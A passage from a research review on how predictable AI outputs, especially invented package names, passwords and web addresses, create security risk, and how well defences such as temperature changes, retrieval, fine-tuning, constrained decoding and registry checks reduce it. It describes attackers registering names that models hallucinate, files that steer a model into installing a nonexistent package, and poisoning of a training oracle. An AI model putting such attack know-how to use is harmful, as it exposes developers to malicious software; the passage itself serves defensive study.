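Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, describe the same pattern in real models. They chose tasks for which they knew every valid answer, such as naming a random US state or writing a string of random digits, and calculated the exact probability of each answer. When a small Olmo model wrote digits, a higher temperature spread its answers out, but the probability of invalid output grew faster. The trade-off got worse as the strings lengthened from two digits to four.

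There is also a proven limit for an idealised model in which each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by a constant factor. If nearly all of the output has to be valid, no temperature can preserve more than about half of the possible variety at each step where there is a choice. For four random digits, that leaves the equivalent of at most about 625 equally likely strings, a sixteenth of the 10,000 that a proper random generator uses.

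Many samplers discard unlikely tokens to keep out invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found valid and invalid tokens mixed together in the ranking, so a cut-off either drops valid tokens or lets in invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better. Naming US states was an exception. When the researchers set the cut-off at each step to the exact number of valid tokens, Llama 3.1 8B named only real states and covered them evenly. The usual cut-off rules did worse because they could only estimate that number.

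### Temperature tests on passwords, packages and web addresses

Irregular sampled 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0.7, and 18 of them were the same password. That password came up in all ten tries at 0 and in two of ten at 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows. Ten tries are too few to show a real drop from 36%, because a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56% could produce two in ten. Two of the other passwords at 1.0 had also appeared among the 50, so four of the ten were repeats.

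Spracklen and colleagues measured how often four models invented package names at different temperatures, up to 2 for OpenAI's models and 5 for the open ones. The share of invented packages from OpenAI's models rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then climbed steeply. At 2, it reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. At the highest settings, the open models named more invented packages than real ones. Most services default to a temperature between 0.7 and 1, so they can't raise it much before invented packages become far more common.

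The researchers also tried making the output less varied by discarding low-probability tokens, but the invention rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. Many invented names apparently consist of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which fits with how often the same name reappeared in the repeat test.

Unit 42 compared web addresses generated at three temperatures. The share that led nowhere was 34.6% at 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. Part of the rise at 1.5 may come from counting each different address only once, which gives varied errors more weight. The share that security systems had flagged as malicious stayed between 0.57% and 0.63%. Some wrong domains appeared at every setting, including the one that later hosted the fake postal marketplace.

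Whether a higher temperature helps depends on how much less often the most common wrong answer appears and how many more wrong answers there are. None of the three studies reported both numbers.

### More errors, fewer on the same name

An invented example shows how the error rate and the share of errors on one name interact. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a package. The model gives a wrong name 5% of the time, and 40% of its wrong answers are the same name, so 20 of its 50 errors are on one name. A more varied version is wrong 8% of the time, but only 10% of its wrong answers are the same name, so eight of its 80 errors are on one name. With the more varied version, an attacker who registered the most common wrong name would reach 60% fewer people, but 60% more people would get a wrong name.

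More varied output reduces the attacker's reach only if the most common error's share of all errors falls by a larger factor than the error rate rises. Here the error rate rose by a factor of 1.6, so that share had to fall below 25% to reduce the attacker's reach.

The comparison also assumes that the attacker registers only one name. Registration is free, and if the 80 errors fell evenly on ten names, an attacker who registered all ten would reach 80 people, whereas the more repetitive model made only 50 errors in total.

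The risk also depends on whether attackers target the most common names. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the names his models invented. If names were registered at random, only the total number of errors would matter, not how often each name was repeated. At that 1% rate, the repetitive model in the example would lead to 0.5 installs of a stranger's package per 1,000 requests, and the varied one to 0.8. So far there is no sign that registrations are concentrated on the most common names, but the counts are far too small to settle the question.

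### Prompts that ask for variety

Researchers have tried to get more varied answers without raising the temperature, mostly because repetitive writing is dull. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The researchers then raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, which drops any token whose probability is too small compared with the most likely token's. With these settings, 61% of the pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. The researchers concluded that developers would also need to change how they train models.

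*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes that conclusion. Its reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in diversity from the method, so min-p's failure shows little about other approaches. But the paper accepts that answers cluster. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 recent models, 80.5% used a river.

The same researchers then reworded the request in five ways, for example by asking for an unexpected comparison or telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Over 12 topics, the share of answers built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% with the strongest wordings. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring what matters for security, since an attacker guessing the most common idea would be right about one time in three instead of one in two. The percentages need some caution because they cover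 only the answers that the labelling model could assign to an idea, and the share it couldn't assign rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The number of distinct ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers didn't check whether the answers got better or worse.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The idea is that a model asked for a single answer gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives answers closer to the spread it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by how much they differed in meaning.

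Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on an open model, Tulu 3, at each stage of its training. The model had a diversity score of 45% before fine-tuning. After preference training, it scored 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. So the trained model still had at least some of its earlier variety, and a prompt could bring it out.

Human raters saw less improvement than the scores suggest. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ratings rose from 2.74 to 3.06 for pairs of stories and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems. Jokes improved far more, from 1.83 to 3.01, but just asking for a list of five jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether the probabilities add much. It measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model could list. With up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered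 90% when asked for all the valid answers and 84% when asked for probabilities as well. A small Llama model covered 89% without probabilities and 90% with them.

A Claude model judged that the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered writing quality. The loss was smaller for larger models, and versions that added reasoning or several rounds of requests sometimes improved quality. On factual questions, nearly all the answers stayed correct. But each question, such as naming a US state, had at least 20 right answers, so a model could vary its answers a lot without making a mistake, whereas someone who wants the package for a particular tool usually needs one exact name.

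*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) criticises most evaluations for measuring diversity and quality separately. It also mentions String Seed of Thought, a method that uses random strings as a source of entropy for the model's choice. When every option is acceptable, as in choosing among ten good metaphors, a string from a proper random generator could make the choice unpredictable. If the model writes the string itself, the choice will probably have the same biases as the model's passwords.

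Developers also have a reason unrelated to security to restore variety in models' output. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying solutions and getting a score for each. *PRISM* (2026) argues that once the attempts all look alike, the scores stop leading to better solutions, and it trains models to produce different correct solutions on demand. Future models may therefore repeat themselves less, but these papers don't test whether they would also invent the same package names less often.

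### Switching between models

A company could also send each request to a different model, so that what an attacker learned from one would not apply to the others. In Churilov's data on package names, the 104 names that all five models invent account for 42% of all the invented mentions. Switching among those models would therefore avoid at most 58% of the errors that the attacker had prepared for, on average, even if each of the other names came from only one model. The real figure must be lower, because exactly four of the models share another 128 names, and two or three of them share still more.

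Switching between models at random also means sometimes using worse ones. The five models' error rates average 4.46% per package mention, while the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, is at 3.63%. A company that moved from Haiku to a random rotation would get nearly a quarter more invented names. It would avoid some of Haiku's errors, but this helps only against an attacker who has studied Haiku and not the others, and studying all five costs little.

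Switching models looks more promising for repository addresses, because different models seldom gave the same unregistered address in the HalluSquatting tests. But for two projects, all six models gave the same one, so switching would have changed little.

In open-ended writing, *Artificial Hivemind* found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between answers from different models and warned that combining models may not bring real variety. Those figures overstate the problem, because the reanalysis found that answers expressing different ideas typically score about 70% to 72%. The river metaphors are better evidence that models from different companies favour the same answers.

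### Secrets, names and code

For passwords and keys, the comparison with memory addresses holds completely, provided that a random generator makes the choice. Irregular calls the weakness of model-written passwords "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". It says a note in the agent's instruction file is not enough on its own, and recommends technical controls that block or replace model-written passwords.

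The same approach would deal with placeholder secrets in generated applications. Only the key has to vary, and varying the rest of the program would not reduce the risk further.

Variation in a package's name is an error, because everyone who wants that package needs the same name. Models could vary which real package they recommend, since several often do the same job, and spreading users over them would limit the damage if one were compromised. But Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named a wider range of packages also invented more of them, and that the models with the lowest invention rates scored highest on a test of code quality. This is a correlation across a few models, and more capable models may simply invent fewer packages and write better code. Still, it does not support making models recommend a wider range of packages.

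More varied code may reduce the risk, because many different programs can do the same job correctly and an attack written for one may fail on another. But a random change to a program, unlike a random memory address, can break it or introduce a new flaw. Someone has to test and review each version separately and, when a flaw turns up in one, check whether the others have it too.

Training narrows a model's output. On programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the lost variety consisted of wrong solutions, so simply undoing the narrowing would bring back a lot of bad code. Rewriting code in a different style also leaves many of the recurring weaknesses in place. For example, a login page that doesn't limit password attempts is open to guessing however its code is written.

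Uniform code even helps people who look for flaws. Invicti could add the most common placeholder secrets to its scanner because so many generated applications shared them. If each application had a slightly different but still guessable secret, the scanner would need a much longer list and would miss more of the secrets.

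## Whether calibration and checking reduce the risk

Varied output doesn't help much when only one answer is right, so the alternative is to stop a wrong answer before somebody acts on it. A model could decline when it is unsure, or a separate program could check its answer. Researchers have mostly tried both on package names, because software can look a name up in a registry. They have also mostly used small open models, which outsiders can retrain or modify, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

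### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests reward guessing over expressing uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Developers who choose models by these scores end up with models that guess.

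Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, so declining is better. At 75%, guessing and declining have the same average score.

Scoring like this could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but it would do much less about wrong answers the model is sure of. Some errors are also hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. This may apply to package names, since registries contain many packages that hardly anyone has written about.

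### Asking a model about its own names

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether four models could recognise invented names by giving them a mix of real and invented names and asking whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with precision and recall of 0.89 on names from its own answers. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek scored around 0.8. CodeLlama called most names valid, whether or not they were real.

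Three of the four models could usually reject the package names they had invented when asked a yes-or-no question about them. This is probably because a model asked for a package has to name one, while a yes-or-no question lets it answer no.

The models' ability to recognise invented package names helped less than their test scores had indicated. The researchers had two of the models review their package lists and try again without the names they rejected, up to five times. The share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek and from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama. DeepSeek had recognised nearly 80% of its invented names in the earlier test, yet reviewing cut its share of invented packages by only about a fifth. When a model drops one name, it has to find another, which may also be invented.

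Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, got a similar result when they compared seven defences on eight small open models in four programming languages. Self-review cut the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 25.6%. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 1 also gave 25.6%, without any reviewing. However, two of the models had rates that match to the decimal at both temperatures in all four languages, which is very unlikely unless the setting had no effect.

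Self-checks can also raise many false alarms, because most of the package names a model writes are real. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of the Python package names it wrote, or about 36 in every 1,000. A check that catches 89% of those finds 32. If it also wrongly rejects 11% of real names, it flags 106 of the other 964, so about three in four of its warnings are false.

### Wrong names that look certain

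Another approach is to measure disagreement between repeated answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure called semantic entropy. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy across the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero bits, while ten answers with different meanings give 3.3 bits, which suggests that the model is making something up.

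When a model gives the same wrong name every time, its answers show zero disagreement, just as they do when it consistently gives a correct name. A disagreement detector would therefore tend to miss the 43% of invented names that returned every time in Spracklen and colleagues' repeat test, which are the names most worth registering for an attacker. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which change from one try to the next, and did not claim that it catches consistent ones.

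Checking with a second model has a similar weakness if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, the researchers took 85 requests that Llama 3.1 8B had failed and gave them to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model failed on 71 of them (84%), often inventing the same names. The researchers recommend using a second model from another company but did not test one. It would probably help, though not with the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

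### Showing the model real packages

Retrieval gives a model facts before it answers. Spracklen and colleagues had a model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could help with, which produced about 65,000 short statements. For each request, a search program added the five closest statements to the prompt. The rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek and from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama.

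Retrieval was also the best defence on average in Djire and colleagues' comparison, with a rate of 18.1% against 29.7% for no defence. It lowered the average by more than 20 percentage points in Ruby and in Rust. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, including one DeepSeek model that went from 10.2% to 36.0%. The researchers suspect that their index of npm packages or the way they searched it caused this, and they advise checking both before relying on retrieval. They also write that retrieval never raised the rate in the other three languages, but their table shows a small rise for Mistral in Rust.

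Four of the other defences changed how the model picks tokens, for example by comparing its probabilities with those of a smaller model. Three of them did not lower the average rate. The fourth, called nudging, lets another model supply a token when the main one is unsure. It worked best in JavaScript, but 29% of the Rust programs that one DeepSeek model wrote with it had syntax errors.

### Wrong names in the request

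A wrong package name can also come from a file the model reads, as react-codeshift did. Djire and colleagues simulated something close to this with 4,000 requests, each telling the model to install and use a particular package that did not exist. Without a defence, between 47% and 93% of the packages in the answers were invented, depending on the model and language. In Python, retrieval reduced the average across the eight models from about 73% to about 38%. Retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

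The test in *Names Can Hurt* looked more reassuring. When researchers requested ten made-up packages by name, Llama 3.1 8B used the requested name only once. It replaced six with real packages and three with names that the detector still flagged as suspicious. But in the larger test, 71% of the same model's Python packages were invented. Ten requests are very few, and Djire and colleagues' prompts were direct orders to install the package, which probably explains much of the gap.

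### Retraining

Spracklen and colleagues got their largest reduction by fine-tuning the two models on 560,000 of the earlier answers, after filtering out every invented name. The rate fell to 2.7% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for CodeLlama.

According to the paper's abstract, the defences reduce invented packages "while maintaining code quality". The paper's own table contradicts this for fine-tuning. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the share DeepSeek solved at the first try fell from 51.4% to 25.3% after fine-tuning, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The body of the paper acknowledges the loss and suggests retrieval and self-review as alternatives, but reports no test of code quality for either.

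*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports larger losses for the same fine-tuned models. On HumanEval, DeepSeek fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama from 18.3% to 4.3%. The starting scores differ because the two teams tested differently, but both found that DeepSeek lost about 26 points.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced adaptive unlearning, a more selective kind of retraining that does less damage. The model writes code, and a program checks every package name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the tokens of real package names more likely and those of invented names less likely, while keeping the remaining text close to what the model would have written before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it, so that training doesn't fix the problem for only one phrasing.

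This method cut invented packages from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the model's average score on four coding tests rose by 1.6 points. In a 16-billion-parameter model, it cut invented packages from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average score fell by 4.2 points.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented package names, and tested it on two rewordings of each. The 40 test prompts were new to the model but covered the same 20 tasks. The retraining also changed answers to ordinary instructions, which shifted by 0.99 on a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved, compared with 1.42 for answers about packages and 0.08 for code.

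### Blocking invented names as the model writes

PackMonitor uses constrained decoding, in which software blocks certain tokens while the model generates text. It has no effect until the model writes "pip install", after which it allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. If the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, the model could follow "num" only with "py" or "ba", and could end the name only after writing one of the three in full.

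Liu and colleagues tested this on five small models with rates between 3.3% and 8.4%, and all five rates fell to zero. Checking every token against so many names could be slow, but the software prepares the list in advance. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, which added at most about 0.6 seconds. Without this preparation, they took three to six times as long.

HumanEval scores did not change, but this is a weak test because the software acts only on install commands, and HumanEval asks for short functions that rarely need one.

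A bigger concern is that when the model starts to write an invented name, the software makes it complete a real one that begins the same way, and that package may have nothing to do with the task. Liu and colleagues counted the packages the models named but did not check whether they were the right ones. A wrong package that installs without an error could be harder to notice than a missing one. The software also does not cover other places where code lists its packages, such as requirements files. Because it changes the model's token probabilities directly, a customer who only sends requests to a company's model can't add it.

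### What an existence check misses

A check that blocks only non-existent package names stops only install commands that would have failed anyway. It lets through the dangerous names, which are the ones that somebody has registered.

Existence checks are still useful when a model writes a package name, because an attacker may not have registered it yet. The react-codeshift name sat in public files for about three months before Eriksen registered it, and a check when the model wrote those files would have kept the name out of them. But if an attacker has registered the name by the time of installation, the check can't distinguish the attacker's package from a genuine one. Spracklen and colleagues gave this as their reason for rejecting a simple comparison with the registry's list.

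Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing PackMonitor's list regularly so that it includes new packages, but each refresh also adds any packages attackers have registered since the last one. Leaving the list unchanged keeps those out, but also excludes genuine new packages.

Adaptive unlearning has the same weakness during training. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the program that checks names counts it as real, and the training makes the model more likely to suggest it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise training only on an audited list. Such poisoning should be uncommon, since people had registered only about 1% of the names in Churilov's study after six months, but nothing in the training process would reveal it.

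A package name can also belong to a real package that has nothing to do with the request. This can happen when an import name is used as a package name, or after a registry removes malware. npm leaves placeholders where it has removed malicious packages, and these pass an existence check even though none is the package the programmer wanted.

A check can also make the opposite error and flag a module that doesn't need to be installed. Python's built-in modules, such as math and json, are not on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that treating these as invented raised the apparent rate of invented packages for Python by 7.6 points with no defence and by up to 9.4 points with one.

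### Judging a package by its record

The detector in *Names Can Hurt* adds a second step for names that exist. It checks how many maintainers the package lists, whether it links to a GitHub page, and eight features of the name itself. If it flags anything, the model generates another answer at a higher temperature, and if that fails, the request goes to the larger model.

Of 300 requests, 186 produced code with no flagged names on the first attempt. Retrying fixed 28 more and the larger model fixed another 14, for a total of 228 (76%). The other 72 would have ended in a warning. About a third of the requests were deliberate attempts to make the model invent a package. The smaller model failed on at most 10% of the tasks in each of several routine sets, but on 73% of the hardest deliberate attempts.

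The researchers also claim to have cut the failure rate from 79% to 28.7%, but the 79% comes from an early version of their software that mistook ordinary English words in the answers for packages, so it doesn't show what happens without a detector. Much of the improvement came from fixing that mistake. "Clean" means only that the detector raised no flag, not that anybody checked the code.

A simple rule that flags only packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did as well as the trained classifier. An attacker could get around it by filling in either detail, which the researchers did not test. The rule would also flag genuine new packages. The researchers expect these to look suspicious for months, and PyPI's public data often don't show maintainers at all.

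Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Their software starts with an estimate of how reliable each warning sign is and updates it as evidence comes in. A team could then block packages above 90%, for example, and have a person review anything above 30%.

The researchers tested the metadata check on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. On realistic tasks, the models built for coding invented almost no packages. On a second set of tasks, about obscure or invented libraries, the check raised ten flags that a plain registry lookup missed. All ten concerned the same two packages, which were recent and listed no author. The researchers stress that both may be legitimate and put the chance that they are not at about 30%. If that figure is right, about seven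 in ten such warnings concern harmless packages.

The probabilities seem well calibrated. The average gap between the stated probability and the share of flags that were correct was 1.6 percentage points for the registry lookup and 2.9 with the metadata check added. But the test contained no package known to be malicious, so these results don't show that the software can spot an attack.

### Searching before fetching

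An agent can also search for the right package or repository before it downloads anything. In the HalluSquatting tests, Cursor seldom got the address wrong when it searched first and almost always got it wrong when it didn't. Searching reduced errors more than any of the changes to the model described above, but agents often skipped it. The application that runs the agent would have to enforce the search, for example by refusing to clone a repository whose address didn't come from the user or a search result.

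Search can also return fraudulent pages, as when Perplexity put a scammer's page at the top of its answer about Wells Fargo. An attacker with a convincing page could mislead even an agent that always searches. The agent would need to check what it finds against something harder to fake, such as a link from the project's official site.

### What registries and installers can do

Registries can stop anyone from registering a particular name. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and rejects some names that are too similar to existing ones, but these rules left dozens of the names on Churilov's original list available to register. npm reserves some prefixes for the organisations that own them, and its placeholders stop an attacker from reusing the name of a removed malicious package.

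Predictability helps defenders. Blocking the 104 names that all five models invented would remove up to 42% of the exposure in Churilov's data. More than 2,000 rarer names would remain, and new models would probably need a new list. Researchers also need a way to report such lists to package registries. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed him to a reward programme that didn't suit this kind of disclosure.

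A defender can register a package name before an attacker does, as Lanyado and Eriksen did. This takes little effort for a few names but isn't practical for the 205,474 that Spracklen and colleagues collected. They decided against publishing even empty packages, because they thought it would mislead people, waste the registry's resources and possibly break its terms.

Some package managers, including pnpm for JavaScript, can impose a waiting period by refusing any release younger than a chosen age. This would have stopped the days-old package that Softjourn's engineer caught by hand. A waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware before it ends, and some PhantomRaven packages had been on npm for about two months before Koi Security reported them. It can also delay urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions.

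An approved list is stricter, because the installer accepts only packages that somebody has already reviewed. It stops an attacker's new package whether or not the name is predictable. Liu and colleagues say PackMonitor can use such a list in place of PyPI's, so a model could write only approved names after an install command. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists a blunt tool that needs constant updating. Neither kind of control protects against an attacker who takes over a package that people already trust.

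### What the defences cost

Researchers have measured some of these costs and only predicted others.

| Defence | Measured effect on invented packages | Measured cost | Expected, not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own names | 16.1% to 13.0% (DeepSeek), 26.3% to 25.5% (CodeLlama) | 5% to 94% more time | Real packages wrongly dropped |
| Retrieval | 29.7% to 18.1% on average | 10% to 70% more time, more invented names in JavaScript | Effect on code quality |
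| Fine-tuning | 16.1% to 2.7% (DeepSeek), 26.3% to 10.3% (CodeLlama) | DeepSeek solved about half as many HumanEval problems | Retraining as packages change |
| Adaptive unlearning | 21.2% to 2.6% (smaller model), 27.8% to 6.1% (larger) | Larger model lost 4.2 points on coding tests | Reinforcing an attacker's package |
| Constrained decoding | To zero after install commands | 7% to 28% more time | Real but unsuitable packages |
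| Registry check plus package record | 76% of runs ended with no flagged name | 24% of runs ended in a warning | New genuine packages rejected |
| Waiting periods and approved lists | None | None | Delayed fixes, time spent on reviews |

The time figures come from Liu and colleagues, who ran self-review and retrieval alongside PackMonitor. They also found that some of the apparent gain came from the model recommending fewer packages. With self-review, CodeLlama's error rate fell from 6.3% to 4.0%, but it named only half as many packages. With retrieval added, the rate fell to 1.3% and the number of packages dropped by more than three quarters. Djire and colleagues therefore also scored whether the packages were useful for the task, and by that measure setting the temperature to 0 gave the best balance.

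The least studied drawback of checking is the time it takes people. If about 4% of the packages a model names are invented and somebody has registered 1% of those, roughly one mention in 2,500 is an invented name that leads to a stranger's package. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine packages would raise about 24 false alarms for each such mention, and most of the registered packages are probably harmless too. None of these studies measured how long developers keep reading warnings when so many are false alarms.
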